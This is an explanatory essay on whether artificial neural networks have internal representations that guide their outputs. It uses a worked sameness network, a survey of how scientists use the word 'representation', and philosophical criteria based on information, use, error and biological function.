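# Do neural networks have internal representations that guide their outputs?

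## What it means to say that a network represents something

Realism about neural network representations is the view that artificial neural networks have internal states that stand for things, such as the grammar of a sentence or the position on a game board, and that these states guide the networks' outputs because of what they stand for. Machine-learning researchers often write as though this view were obvious. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), for example, describes GPT-type language models, which underlie many chatbots, as developing representations of grammar, factual knowledge and patterns of reasoning while they learn to complete text. Philosophers have argued for decades about what would make such a claim true of a brain, and they now have the same argument about networks. Part of the disagreement arises because engineers and philosophers use the word "representation"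 for different things.

### Units, layers and activation vectors

A neural network is a large mathematical function made up of many small ones. Its basic parts are units, each of which holds one number at a time, called its activation. The units are arranged in layers. The input layer takes in the data as numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for words. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The output layer produces the result, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. In most networks, a training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them gradually until the outputs score well on a large set of examples.

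An activation vector is the list of numbers that a group of units takes on for one input. A layer of 1,000 units produces 1,000 numbers for each picture or sentence, and those numbers define a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network, small enough to run with pencil and paper, that performs a task the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of pictures, such as a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say whether the pairs match. They match only if the pictures are identical within both pairs or different within both pairs. Psychologists like the task because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but other primates and pigeons have not been shown to.

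The network has four inputs. Inputs x₁ and x₂ code the shapes (1 for a diamond, 0 for a circle), and x₃ and x₄ code the faces (1 for a smile, 0 for a frown). The inputs feed into two hidden layers of four units, followed by a single output y. The non-linear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

| Layer | Unit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | h₁ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) |
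| | h₂ | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) |
| | h₃ | ReLU(x₃ − x₄) |
| | h₄ | ReLU(x₄ − x₃) |
| Second hidden layer | k₁ | ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) |
| | k₂ | ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂) |
| | k₃ | ReLU(h₁ + h₂) |
| | k₄ | ReLU(h₃ + h₄) |
| Output | y | ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄) |

The table contains all the weights. A plus sign marks a weight of 1, a minus sign a weight of −1, and a missing term a weight of 0. The only exceptions are the weights from k₃ and k₄ to the output, which are −0.99. An output of 0 means "yes, the pairs match", and any output above 0 means "no".

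The input (1, 0, 1, 1) represents a diamond and a circle, then two smiling faces. In the first hidden layer, h₁ is 1 − 0 = 1. The sum for h₂ is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and h₃ and h₄ are both 1 − 1 = 0. The activation vector is (1, 0, 0, 0). In the second hidden layer, k₁ is 1, k₂ is 0 because its sum is −1, k₃ is 1 and k₄ is 0. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the network answers "no", which is correct because only the shapes differ.

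Changing the third input so that the first face frowns gives (1, 0, 0, 1). The first hidden layer also becomes (1, 0, 0, 1). The sums for k₁ and k₂ both cancel to 0, while k₃ and k₄ are each 1. The output unit receives −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, ReLU turns this into 0, and the answer is "yes". This is also correct, because both pairs are mixed.

If the −0.99 weights were −1, the mismatch in the first example would give 1 − 1 = 0 and look like a match. If they were +0.99, the second example would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer "no". For any input, h₁ + h₂ equals the absolute difference |x₁ − x₂|, and h₃ + h₄ equals |x₃ − x₄|. The network takes the absolute difference between these two values and subtracts 0.99 times each of them, which gives the correct answer on all sixteen possible inputs. Geiger and colleagues simplified this network from a larger one in *Causal Abstraction*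 (2023), which gives the same formula for the larger network, with 1 − ε in place of 0.99, where ε is a small number.

We can divide the small network into two parts after its first hidden layer. The earlier part turns four inputs into the activation vector (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄), and the later part turns that vector into an answer. The later part has no other access to the pictures, so it cannot use any information the vector leaves out. For example, two frowning faces produce the same zeros in h₃ and h₄ as two smiling ones, so the answer cannot depend on whether the faces were frowning or smiling. We can divide a large language model in the same way at any layer, as long as we include every unit that passes numbers forward. Most of the debate about representation concerns which claims about the activations at such a point are justified.

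### Two senses of "representation"

An engineer can call the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) a representation of the input without having to prove anything further. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls this a thinner use of the word, common throughout machine learning, in which "representation" is often just a synonym for "intermediate activation". This use is close to how the field defines itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) traces it to a canonical 2015 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues, which presents deep learning as representation learning, in which each layer transforms the representation at one level into a slightly more abstract one.

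*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes the most permissive definition of representation, under which any function of some data represents that data, provided the function is not constant. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and the hidden layer of an untrained network with random weights represents the network's input.

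This permissive sense is adequate for engineering. As Baker and colleagues note, it lets researchers study which encodings keep the information a task needs and discard the rest, without first settling a philosophical dispute. But it can't account for error. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image will reach left for a cup on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. Their brain states still carry as much information about the cup as anyone else's, because each position of the cup produces a distinct state. The permissive sense also doesn't settle what a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so in this sense it represents all three at once.

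Explanations of what networks do often need more than the engineering sense of "representation". Harding imagines BERT, a language model from 2018, after further training to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion may well be false, but to find out, we have to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, correctly or incorrectly. The engineering sense does not help, since BERT has intermediate activations for "waltzes" whether it treats the word as a noun or a verb.

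The researcher's suggestion uses "representation" in the philosophical sense, meaning an internal state that stands for something, can misrepresent it, and helps to explain behaviour by standing for it. Philosophers disagree over the exact conditions, and Baker and colleagues doubt that even they could all agree on a single concept. They settle on the neutral term "internal state" for anything measurable inside a system, whether or not it represents anything. An activation vector is an internal state by definition, but it takes an argument to show that it is also a representation in the philosophical sense.

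### Vehicle, content and target domain

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicles and the layout of the streets is their content. In a neural network, the vehicle is some numerical state and the content is what that state is about.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, tend to use the word "feature" both for the part of a network that represents something and for the thing it represents. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues, where features are at one point parts of the network joined by weights and at another the heads of dogs. Distinguishing the two meanings separates two research questions, and answering one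 may not answer the other. The first is what a model represents, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. The second is where and how the model represents it, including at which layer and whether in single units or in directions through activation space.

A target domain is the whole subject matter that a network is said to represent, as opposed to the content of one state. For a network trained on a board game, the target domain is the board, and the content of one state might be that a certain square is empty. The term is used especially in accounts on which representations work like maps. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) describes these accounts as holding that internal states represent a target domain by sharing structure with it that the system can use. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026)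 addresses a different question, which is whether a whole network, rather than a state inside it, can represent a phenomenon as a scientific model does.

In the sameness network, Geiger and colleagues propose that h₃ and h₄ together represent whether the two faces show the same expression. The vehicle is the pair of units. The expressions match when both units are 0 and differ when either is 1. Neither unit is enough on its own. For example, h₃ is 0 when the expressions match, but also when only the second face smiles. The target domain is the set of shapes and faces in the pictures.

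The proposal by Geiger and colleagues assumes that the inputs and the output already have content, so that x₃ is about a face and y is an answer. The middle of the network then gets its content from its place between the inputs and the output. They deliberately leave aside how the inputs and the output get their content.

Vehicles in trained networks are rarely as simple as two labelled units. Harding considers the natural vehicle to be the pattern of activation vectors across all the inputs of a task, because one vector alone doesn't show how the state varies with the property. Nicholas Shea, a philosopher whose theory of representation is often cited in these discussions, describes computation in the brain as taking place between regions of an activation space, and thinks such accounts apply equally well to deep neural networks.

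### What realism claims

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is unusually direct in its realism. It holds that activations in well-trained networks that generalise are representations, in the sense that they correspond with entities in the world. Most realists want more than correspondence. The full realist view combines claims about content, determinacy and guidance, and a person can accept some of these and reject the rest.

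Realists about content claim that some of a network's internal states are about something, and that this is a fact about the network and its circumstances. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, takes from the philosopher William Ramsey the tenet that content "is not simply derived from our own interpretive activities". If h₃ and h₄ concern facial expressions only because someone labelled the inputs "faces", they don't have content in the realist's sense.

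The claim about determinacy is that a state's content is reasonably specific. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks what makes a state represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. The question goes back to Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. Suppose a certain brain state occurs when a person sees a dog, and also when the person sees a horse on a dark evening. The intuitive interpretation is that the state represents dogs and the horse was a mistake. As Landau and Keren explain, the causal record fits equally well with the state representing dogs-or-horses-in-the-dark, in which case there was no mistake.

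The problem arises even in the sameness network. When h₃ is 1 and h₄ is 0, the vehicle could mean "the faces differ" or, more specifically, "only the first face smiles". One reason to prefer the first reading is that every unit in the second hidden layer gives h₃ and h₄ the same weight, so swapping their values could never change the answer. We cannot use the weights to choose between "the expressions are the same" and "the two input numbers are equal", because those are true or false together on every input. Realists do not have to remove every ambiguity. Heemskerk, for example, requires only that content be determinate enough to be explanatory. But realists do need to say what narrows the options, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is a state's causes, its use or the system's history.

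The claim that a network's representations guide its outputs is trivially true if "representation" means any intermediate activation. The later part of a feedforward network computes the output from the activation vector, so fixing the vector fixes the output, even in a network with random weights that does nothing useful. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Ramsey's complaint that counting every causal intermediary as a representation leaves the representational theory of mind "an utterly vacuous outlook", and agrees that the claim about language models would be trivial in this sense.

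The dispute is over whether a state guides outputs because of its content. A state can have content and have effects without having those effects because of its content. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto used to soak up spilled milk. The map has content and it affects the kitchen table, but the layout of Toronto's streets plays no part in that effect. When a driver uses the same map to get across town, the layout matters, because the driver's turns depend on what the map shows.

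Every step in the sameness network is arithmetic, and "same expression" is never an extra term in the sums. The more defensible realist claim is therefore that content explains the network's success, not that it affects the output in addition to the numbers. On this view, the network gets all sixteen inputs right because one state represents whether the faces match, another represents whether the shapes match, and a later stage compares them. Harding ties the philosophical sense of "represent" to the counterfactual claim that the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the property. A critic can accept every number in the table above and still deny that this explanation adds anything to the arithmetic.

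Critics come in several kinds, and some simply stay agnostic about whether representations exist. Three positions recur.

- **Error theory** holds that talk of networks representing things is systematically false: one can describe the numerical operations or the overall mapping from inputs to outputs, but no true explanation in terms of representations lies between them.
- **Deflationism**, which the philosopher Frances Egan defends for cognitive neuroscience, holds that the mathematical function a mechanism computes does the explaining, along with facts about how it does so and what its states covary with, while content is a helpful "gloss" for readers.
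- **Pragmatism** holds that whether a state counts as a representation, and of what, depends partly on what investigators need the notion to explain.

An error theorist would say that units h₃ and h₄ do not represent sameness of expression. A deflationist would keep using the phrase as a convenient label for |x₃ − x₄|, and a pragmatist would first ask what the explanation was for.

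## What researchers say when asked what counts as a representation

Philosophers distinguished the engineering sense of "representation" from the philosophical one, but scientists who use the word every day may not make the same distinction. For a long time, the evidence on this was mostly quotations that philosophers had picked out of scientific papers. Favela and Machery (2023) ran an experiment to gather more systematic evidence, reported in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. The experiment concerned brains, not artificial networks, but it is the best evidence available about what researchers in neighbouring fields commit themselves to when they use the word.

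### The experiment

Luis Favela, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, and Edouard Machery, a philosopher of science, used elicitation, a method from linguistics, to study what researchers mean by "representation". Instead of defining the word, participants apply it to a realistic case, and the experimenter infers what they mean by it. Favela and Machery registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

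Favela and Machery sent 14,338 invitations to academics, though university servers blocked many of them, and also advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. In all, 736 people completed the survey. The researchers then excluded anyone who was not at least a graduate student, could not say what the study had been about, or had given the same rating throughout. They also set aside a small group of cognitive scientists. That left 520 people: 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. The researchers call the sample international, though nearly nine in ten of the neuroscientists and psychologists were in the United States.

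Each participant read four short stories, each about an imaginary brain-recording study. In a typical story, volunteers look at alternating pictures of faces and houses while researchers record from the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Participants saw sample pictures, the location of the recording and a graph of the activity over time, and then rated six descriptions of that activity from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). The descriptions were that the activity represents the faces, is about them, identifies them, responds to them, processes them, and carries information about them. The first three are intentional, meaning that they describe the activity as standing for something, and the next two are causal.

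Each story concerned one feature, and a precise concept of representation should specify whether that feature matters. In the last story, readers rated descriptions in which the brain got something wrong, such as misrepresenting the house. The table gives η², the share of the variation in ratings that each factor accounts for.

| Story | What differed between readers | η², choice of description | η², what differed | η², discipline |
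|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Single neuron, or whole brain area | 0.20 | 0.001 or less | 0.003 |
| Specificity | Responds only to faces, or to houses too | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Function | Mere correlation, or part of a wider face-recognition network | 0.19 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Error | Nothing (the face area responds once to a house) | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |

### What the scientists would and would not agree to

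When asked near the end of the survey whether cognition involves representations, yes or no, an overwhelming majority in all three disciplines answered yes. But the same neuroscientists and psychologists were noncommittal about a particular case. On average, they agreed that the activity responded to the faces, processed them and carried information about them, but neither agreed nor disagreed that it "represents", "is about" or "identifies" them. Their ratings for these three terms clustered around the middle, so the neutral averages did not come from two opposed camps cancelling out.

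This result surprised Favela and Machery, who had predicted that scientists would treat all six descriptions alike. Anyone using "represents" in the more permissive of its two senses, the engineering one, should have accepted it about as readily as "carries information about", but the respondents accepted it less readily. They seem to have thought that representing requires something more, though the rest of the experiment mostly failed to find out what.

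People were about as willing to say "represents" when the recording came from one neuron as when it came from a whole area. Telling them that a wider network used the activity had no detectable effect. Psychologists were clearly more willing to use the word when the area responded only to faces, although even then they were not confident. For neuroscientists, the same comparison gave a p-value of 0.059. Favela and Machery had set a strict threshold of 0.005 and treated values between that and 0.05 as suggestive, so they reported no effect. But 0.059 is so close to 0.05 that the result is poor evidence that neuroscientists don't care whether an area responds only to faces.

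The disciplines differed most on the error story, in which the face area responded to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that the face area had made a mistake, which again went against the registered prediction. Philosophers were less inclined to deny this.

Even that gap is small, and the differences between disciplines are probably less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Each person rated six descriptions per story, and the paper's degrees of freedom match an analysis of roughly 3,100 separate ratings, not 520 people. Someone who rates one description generously is likely to do the same with the next, so treating the ratings as independent overstates the certainty of differences between groups of people. The main finding compares descriptions rated by the same people, so this problem does not undermine it.

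### Is the concept defective?

Favela and Machery's verdict has softened. In a preprint, *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), they argued that researchers are confused about what counts as a representation and that science should reform the concept or eliminate it. In the published paper, they conclude more cautiously that the concept may be imprecise, and they don't choose between reforming and eliminating it. In a later *Precis* for the Brains Blog, they call the concept "unclear" and "confused" but add a third option, leaving it alone. The word "gene", for example, has helped different kinds of biologists talk to one another, perhaps because nobody tied it to one exact meaning.

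Machery explained the two charges in a 2025 podcast discussion, Middlebrooks's *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* He said the concept is unclear because people who apply it commit to little about what follows, and confused because it lumps together representations and natural signs. A representation, such as a map of a city, can be inaccurate, while a natural sign, such as smoke from a fire, cannot. By then Machery had become sceptical that philosophers can reform scientific concepts at all, and Favela wanted to get rid of the concept of representation.

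Neither charge follows directly from the ratings. A person may tick the middle of the scale because they have no clear idea what "represents" means, or because they have a clear and demanding idea and the story leaves out what they need to know. Suppose a neuroscientist thinks a state represents faces only if the rest of the brain uses it to recognise them. The story includes nothing about use, so the right answer for them is "neither agree nor disagree".

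The function story is a fairer test because it supplies the missing information, and the ratings of "represents" still did not change. Ben Baker, lead author of *Use and usability*, questioned this test in a Brains Blog commentary. "Function" can mean the part something plays in a larger system or what it evolved to do. Baker thinks a short survey prompt easily blurs the two, because readers who hear of a large, well-studied brain network tend to assume that it matters for survival. Baker suggested comparing a small network found in only one species with a large, ancient one. In their *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery doubted that mentioning evolution would change anything, but agreed that only an experiment could settle it. Baker hopes to reform the concept and reserve "representation" for cases with evidence of something that can be in error.

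The charge of confusion is weaker still. A reader of the *Precis* wondered whether scientists simply want more evidence before saying that a brain has made a mistake, and Machery conceded that the data could not rule this out. He countered that the face area's role is well established, so responding to a house does not seem to be what it should do. This helps his case a little, but one response to a house is limited evidence, and a careful scientist might decline to call it an error while knowing what an error would be.

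Scientists' answers also don't match how they write. Machery himself remarked that published work on the face area freely attributes representations of faces to it, yet the participants were hesitant to do so. Andrew Richmond (2023), in a commentary that shares the paper's title, suggests one reason in a footnote: the people asking were philosophers, and scientists may know that philosophers are fussy about this word. The neuroscientist John Krakauer said something similar in the podcast. In his experience, neuroscientists constantly use "represents" for plain correlations, and the survey made them consider a distinction that they normally ignore. Machery took the same hesitation to show that they do distinguish representation from correlation. The ratings fit either reading, because a vignette survey records what people endorse when asked, and this may differ from how they use the word in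 their work.

Richmond's main objection would stand even if the survey had measured the concept perfectly. Favela and Machery tested whether "representation" helps scientists sort brain activity into two categories, and Richmond replies that scientists also use concepts for other purposes. Researchers who study misinformation borrow the concept of a virus, and with it the mathematical models of epidemiology, without supposing that a false rumour is a virus. Engineers model traffic with the equations of fluid flow, and a survey that asked them whether traffic is a fluid would miss why they use those equations. *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) develops this objection and recommends a different kind of experiment, in which researchers prompt people to think about a system with one concept or another and measure how their reasoning changes. The proposal is based on a 2010 study by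 the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in which laypeople who had read about a toy system's functions assigned causal responsibility differently from people who had read about its mechanisms.

This defence seems right about the survey. Scientists' trouble with sorting cases does not show that the concept is useless. But the defence does not support realism, which requires that some of the states called representations really are representations. Fluid models of traffic work although traffic is not a fluid, and "representation" could likewise be a productive word in a science of systems that contain no representations.

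Other commentators drew larger morals. Inês Hipólito, in *Representation Crisis*, takes the scientists' hesitation as support for embodied approaches to the mind, on which mental representation is a skill that people acquire within a culture and not a product of neural processes alone. Favela and Machery answered in their *Reply to Inês Hipólito* that the findings favour such a move only if the loose concept has done little to carry ideas between disciplines. The survey offers Hipólito even less than that. Being unsure how to describe one recording is not evidence for a rival theory, and most of the respondents had said that cognition does involve representations. (How much they agreed on is another matter. Inman Harvey, commenting on the *Precis*, pointed out that one person may answer yes because representations explain cognition and another because they are what a theory of cognition has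 to explain.)

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, think the vagueness is unavoidable for now. Cells in the retina respond to pressure on the eyeball as well as to light, yet scientists say the cells represent only light, because light is what matters for explaining vision. Deciding what a state represents therefore depends on knowing what a good explanation of a capacity such as vision looks like, and neuroscientists don't yet know that for most capacities. On this view, more experiments will sharpen the concept, rather than a stipulated definition. Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go*, objects to any such tolerance of vagueness and calls it a sad fate for a deep and important concept.

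### Machine-learning researchers

No survey appears to have asked machine-learning researchers what counts as a representation. Favela and Machery collected addresses for computer scientists as well as other researchers, but left the computer scientists out of their survey. Machery has since acknowledged the narrow sample as a limitation. The closest survey is *Toward Compositional Behavior*, which covers views on whether neural models can handle new combinations of familiar parts. It mentions model representations as something engineers might improve, but does not address what counts as one.

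The results about brains may not carry over to AI. Rosa Cao, a philosopher who trained as a neuroscientist, said in the podcast that people from a computer-science background use "representation" in the engineering sense. If so, they might well agree strongly where the neuroscientists hesitated, but mean less by it. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* reports a related argument by Nina Poth and Annika Schuster that the concept in AI differs from the one in cognitive science with respect to content, the ability to misrepresent, and use. These are informed opinions about usage that nobody has tested with a questionnaire.

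Someone has, however, tried to read researchers' assumptions off their papers. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, the work of a single analyst, Yildiz Culcu, calls itself a systematic review of two decades of literature. Culcu searched four databases, found 27 candidate papers, narrowed them to ten and coded five. The coding scheme has four categories, which come from a debate in the philosophy of science about structure:

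- **Structural realism**: structures exist in nature and science discovers them.
- **Structural idealism**: people impose structures on experience in order to organise and predict it.
- **Eliminative structuralism**: only structures exist, and the things in them are mere nodes.
- **Non-eliminative structuralism**: structures are abstract mathematical objects, and things exist but get their identity from their place in a structure.

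Culcu classified three of the five papers as structural idealist, one as eliminative, one as non-eliminative, and none as structural realist. The review concludes that machine learning has "overwhelmingly" treated networks as tools that construct useful representations rather than discover truths.

Five papers cannot support that, and Culcu says in the review that the sample rules out statistical inference. Reclassifying one paper would change the headline figure of 60% by twenty points. Culcu chose the papers partly because readers could understand them without specialist knowledge, and no second coder checked the classifications. At least three of the five discuss interpretability or explanation in general terms, so they are not the first place to look for claims that a particular network represents a particular thing. The one worked example is also weak. Culcu cites a passage about why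 people want interpretable models as evidence that Zachary Lipton's 2016 paper on interpretability treats structure as imposed. Someone could agree with the whole passage and still think that networks discover real patterns in their data.

Even a large and careful version of this review would answer a different question from the one about realism. Whether a network's internal structure comes from the world or from its architecture and training is a separate question from whether its internal states stand for things and guide its outputs. A network could develop a thoroughly artificial scheme for classifying animals, shaped by the quirks of its training, and still rely on that scheme whenever it labels a photograph.

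## Arguments over what representing requires: information, use, error and function

The neuroscientists and psychologists in Favela and Machery's survey agreed more readily that brain activity carries information about a face than that it represents a face. Most philosophers who write about neural networks also think representing something requires more than carrying information about it, but they disagree about what else it requires.

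### Carrying information

Harding and Yetman both begin with mutual information, which measures how much the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The entropy H(Z) of a variable Z is the average surprise, in bits, of learning its value, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Z|R) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows the value of R. The mutual information between a property Z and an internal state R is the difference between the two:

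I(Z;R) = H(Z) − H(Z|R)

In the sameness network, let Z be whether the two faces have the same expression, and suppose that all sixteen inputs are equally likely. The expressions match half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Units h₃ and h₄ together determine Z, so the pair carries the full bit. Unit h₃ alone carries less. It is 1 a quarter of the time, and then the expressions always differ, so no entropy remains. It is 0 the rest of the time, and then the expressions match with probability 2/3, which leaves about 0.92 bits of entropy. The conditional entropy H(Z | h₃) is therefore 0.75 × 0.92 ≈ 0.69 bits, so h₃ carries about 0.31 bits of information about Z.

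Yetman's information condition requires only more than zero bits, so h₃ meets it, though Yetman expects real systems to rely mostly on states that carry far more. Harding requires enough information for a probe, a small separate model, to predict the property from activation vectors outside its training set. If a probe succeeds, the information must be there, because the probe's average error (measured as cross-entropy) cannot be lower than the conditional entropy of the property given the activations.

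This requirement excludes very little. Mutual information is symmetric, so the faces carry as much information about h₃ as h₃ carries about the faces, yet nobody thinks that a smile represents a hidden unit. Information about the faces also cannot increase as a network processes its input. The raw inputs x₃ and x₄ already carry the full bit about whether the expressions match, so if only information mattered, the hidden layers would add nothing.

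A network can also contain information that doesn't affect its output. Suppose we add a unit k₅ to the second hidden layer, with the same incoming weights as k₄ and an outgoing weight of 0. It is 1 when the expressions differ and 0 when they match, so it carries a full bit of information. But the network would give the same answers without k₅, so we couldn't explain those answers by citing what it represents.

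### Using the information

Harding therefore adds a second criterion, that the system uses the information to perform its task. The obvious test is to remove the information and see whether performance gets worse. This is difficult because we don't know how the later layers extract information about, say, a noun's number. We know all the arithmetic they perform, but it isn't expressed in terms of nouns.

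Her solution is to treat probes as stand-ins for the ways in which the later layers might do it. Not every probe will do. She suggests, as constraints that further evidence could overturn, that a plausible stand-in should be linear (it should do no more than weigh and add the activations before turning the totals into probabilities) and no larger than its accuracy requires. An *ablate* intervention changes the activation vector h into a new vector a(h) so that every successful stand-in g becomes less certain about the property:

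H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

The intervention must also leave the results of probes for other properties roughly unchanged, which Harding calls the control condition. If the output then gets worse in a way that fits the property, the network was using the information.

Ablating a feature gives evidence that the model uses it if the output changes in a way that fits that feature. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If ablating grammatical number leaves the two at 50% each, that is evidence that the model was using number. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its performance is worse, but the number is still right, so the experiment has disturbed something else.

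The control condition is harder to meet. One activation vector may carry information about both the number of each noun and the structure of the whole sentence. An intervention meant to change only number could also disrupt the structure, causing the wrong verb form and a false positive. No experimenter can check every other property, so Harding presents the test as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees. She allows that when two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them, there may be no fact about which one the network represents.

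### Getting something wrong

A researcher can explain why a network succeeds by showing what information it carries and how it uses that information, but explaining a particular failure requires more. Even if BERT's activations carry information about parts of speech and its later layers use it, that doesn't explain what went wrong when BERT rejected "John danced waltzes across the room".

Harding's third criterion is that an activation vector should be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. This is different from not representing it, since a network with no information about parts of speech can't misrepresent them. A network misrepresents the noun "waltzes" when its activations generally carry information about parts of speech, but its later layers process this particular vector as they would the vector for a verb.

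To test for this, Harding defines two interventions. *Modify* moves the stand-in probes' predictions towards a label that the experimenter chooses, and *correct* moves them towards the true label. Suppose the probes give "waltzes" a 90% chance of being a verb and a 10% chance of being a noun. The interventions would then work as follows.

| Intervention | Probes' verdict afterwards | Result that would support the explanation |
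|---|---|---|
| Ablate | 50% verb, 50% noun | BERT does worse on sentences it used to judge correctly, where the part of speech matters |
| Modify | Closer to any chosen label, such as adjective | BERT's output changes as the proposed explanation predicts for that label |
| Correct | 10% verb, 90% noun | BERT gives "grammatical" a higher probability for this sentence |

Harding measures the distance between a target distribution q and a probe's verdict with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are the same. The modify condition is:

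D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h))

When the target is "certainly a noun", the divergence is −log₂ of the probe's probability for "noun". In this example, the correct intervention reduces it from about 3.3 bits to 0.15. If BERT is then more likely to accept the sentence, that is evidence that the vector misrepresented the word. If it isn't, the explanation fails for that layer, and the researcher can try another layer.

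Harding takes the test's standard for better and worse outputs from the task the researcher has specified. She does this to set aside the question of how a network could have a standard of its own. She describes her three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a definition.

### Robust behaviour instead of success

Yetman proposes four conditions that are meant to be sufficient together, without claiming that every representation has to meet them. An internal state R of a system represents a feature z if:

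- **Information**: R carries information about z.
- **Exploitability**: the system can make use of that information, in the sense that R can steer its z-related behaviour in a way that fits the content.
- **Behaviour**: exploiting the information enables robust z-related behaviour, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances would not upset.
- **Role**: R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

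Under the last condition, a thing represents only some of what it carries information about. A printed map of Toronto carries information about the ink that was available at the factory, but its owner does not use that information, so the map does not represent the ink.

Yetman's account differs most from Harding's in that it does not mention success or error. A driver who always holds the map of Toronto with its compass rose pointing the wrong way will reliably get lost, partly because of the map. If representing required success, we would have to say that this driver has no map. Inaccurate representations can also produce success. If a driver stays on the highways, a map that shows only the highways correctly will work as well as a perfect map. Yetman concludes that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, because the result also depends on the procedure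 that uses the map.

Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should help explain any trip across the city, not only the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. The objection seems right, and Harding's approach could probably accommodate it by testing the same state on several tasks.

The case against an error condition is weaker. Harding requires that a state could be wrong, but she does not claim that the error would explain a failure by itself. Yetman's own example assumes that a representation can be wrong, since the highway map is wrong about every other street. The driver with the reversed compass counts as failing only because the driver wants to arrive somewhere. We still need to know where a standard of success for a network would come from.

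### The disjunction problem

Fodor's disjunction problem is that a simple causal theory of representation has trouble accounting for error. On the crude causal theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. If a small fox ever causes the state, the state must instead represent "cat or small fox", so the response to the fox no longer counts as a mistake.

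Harding's and Yetman's conditions do not solve this problem. A state that occurs for cats and for some foxes carries information about cats, but it carries more information about the wider category of cats and those foxes. If the state makes an animal run away, the animal runs robustly from both. A researcher could train one probe on the label "cat" and another on the wider category, and the second might well score higher. The response to a fox counts as an error because the researcher chose the label "cat".

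*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue addressed to interpretability researchers, draws out a practical consequence. Suppose an image-generating network is cleaning up a noisy picture of a cow at night and turns the cow into a horse because its activation vector for horses was wrongly active. A researcher looking for a vector that is active when and only when horses are present will reject this one, or may keep it but label it "polysemantic", meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. In both cases, the researcher mistakes the network's error for a fact about what the vector means.

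Correlation also fails to settle which stage of a causal chain is represented. When someone sees a dog, the brain's response correlates with the dog, the light it reflects and the pattern on the retina. Similarly, an image classifier's activations may correlate with both the dog and an arrangement of pixel values. For this reason, Landau and Keren deny that similarity between two models' activations can show what either model represents.

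### Functions and selection

Teleosemantics, the most influential answer, holds that a state's content depends on its function, in the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it helped our ancestors survive, which explains why hearts exist now. A heart that stops still has that function. Similarly, a state could have the function of occurring when a horse is present, even if a cow sometimes triggers it at night. Its occurrence in response to the cow would then be a malfunction.

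The theories differ over which function matters. Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, but he found that it can be unclear what that function is. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards the low-oxygen sediment they need. A person with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets have then misrepresented where there is little oxygen if their function is to indicate that, but they have made no error if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

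Ruth Millikan bases a signal's content on the part of the organism that uses the signal. When a frog sees something small, dark and moving, a signal in its visual system makes it flick out its tongue. For Millikan, the signal's content is the condition that had to hold for this behaviour to benefit frogs in the past, so the content is "frog food". Karen Neander looks instead at the part that produces the signal. Natural selection can favour only sensitivities that a visual system has, and nothing in a frog's eye responds to nutritional value, so on her view the content is closer to "something small, dark and moving". If a frog snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet, the signal is therefore a misrepresentation on Millikan's view but not on Neander's.

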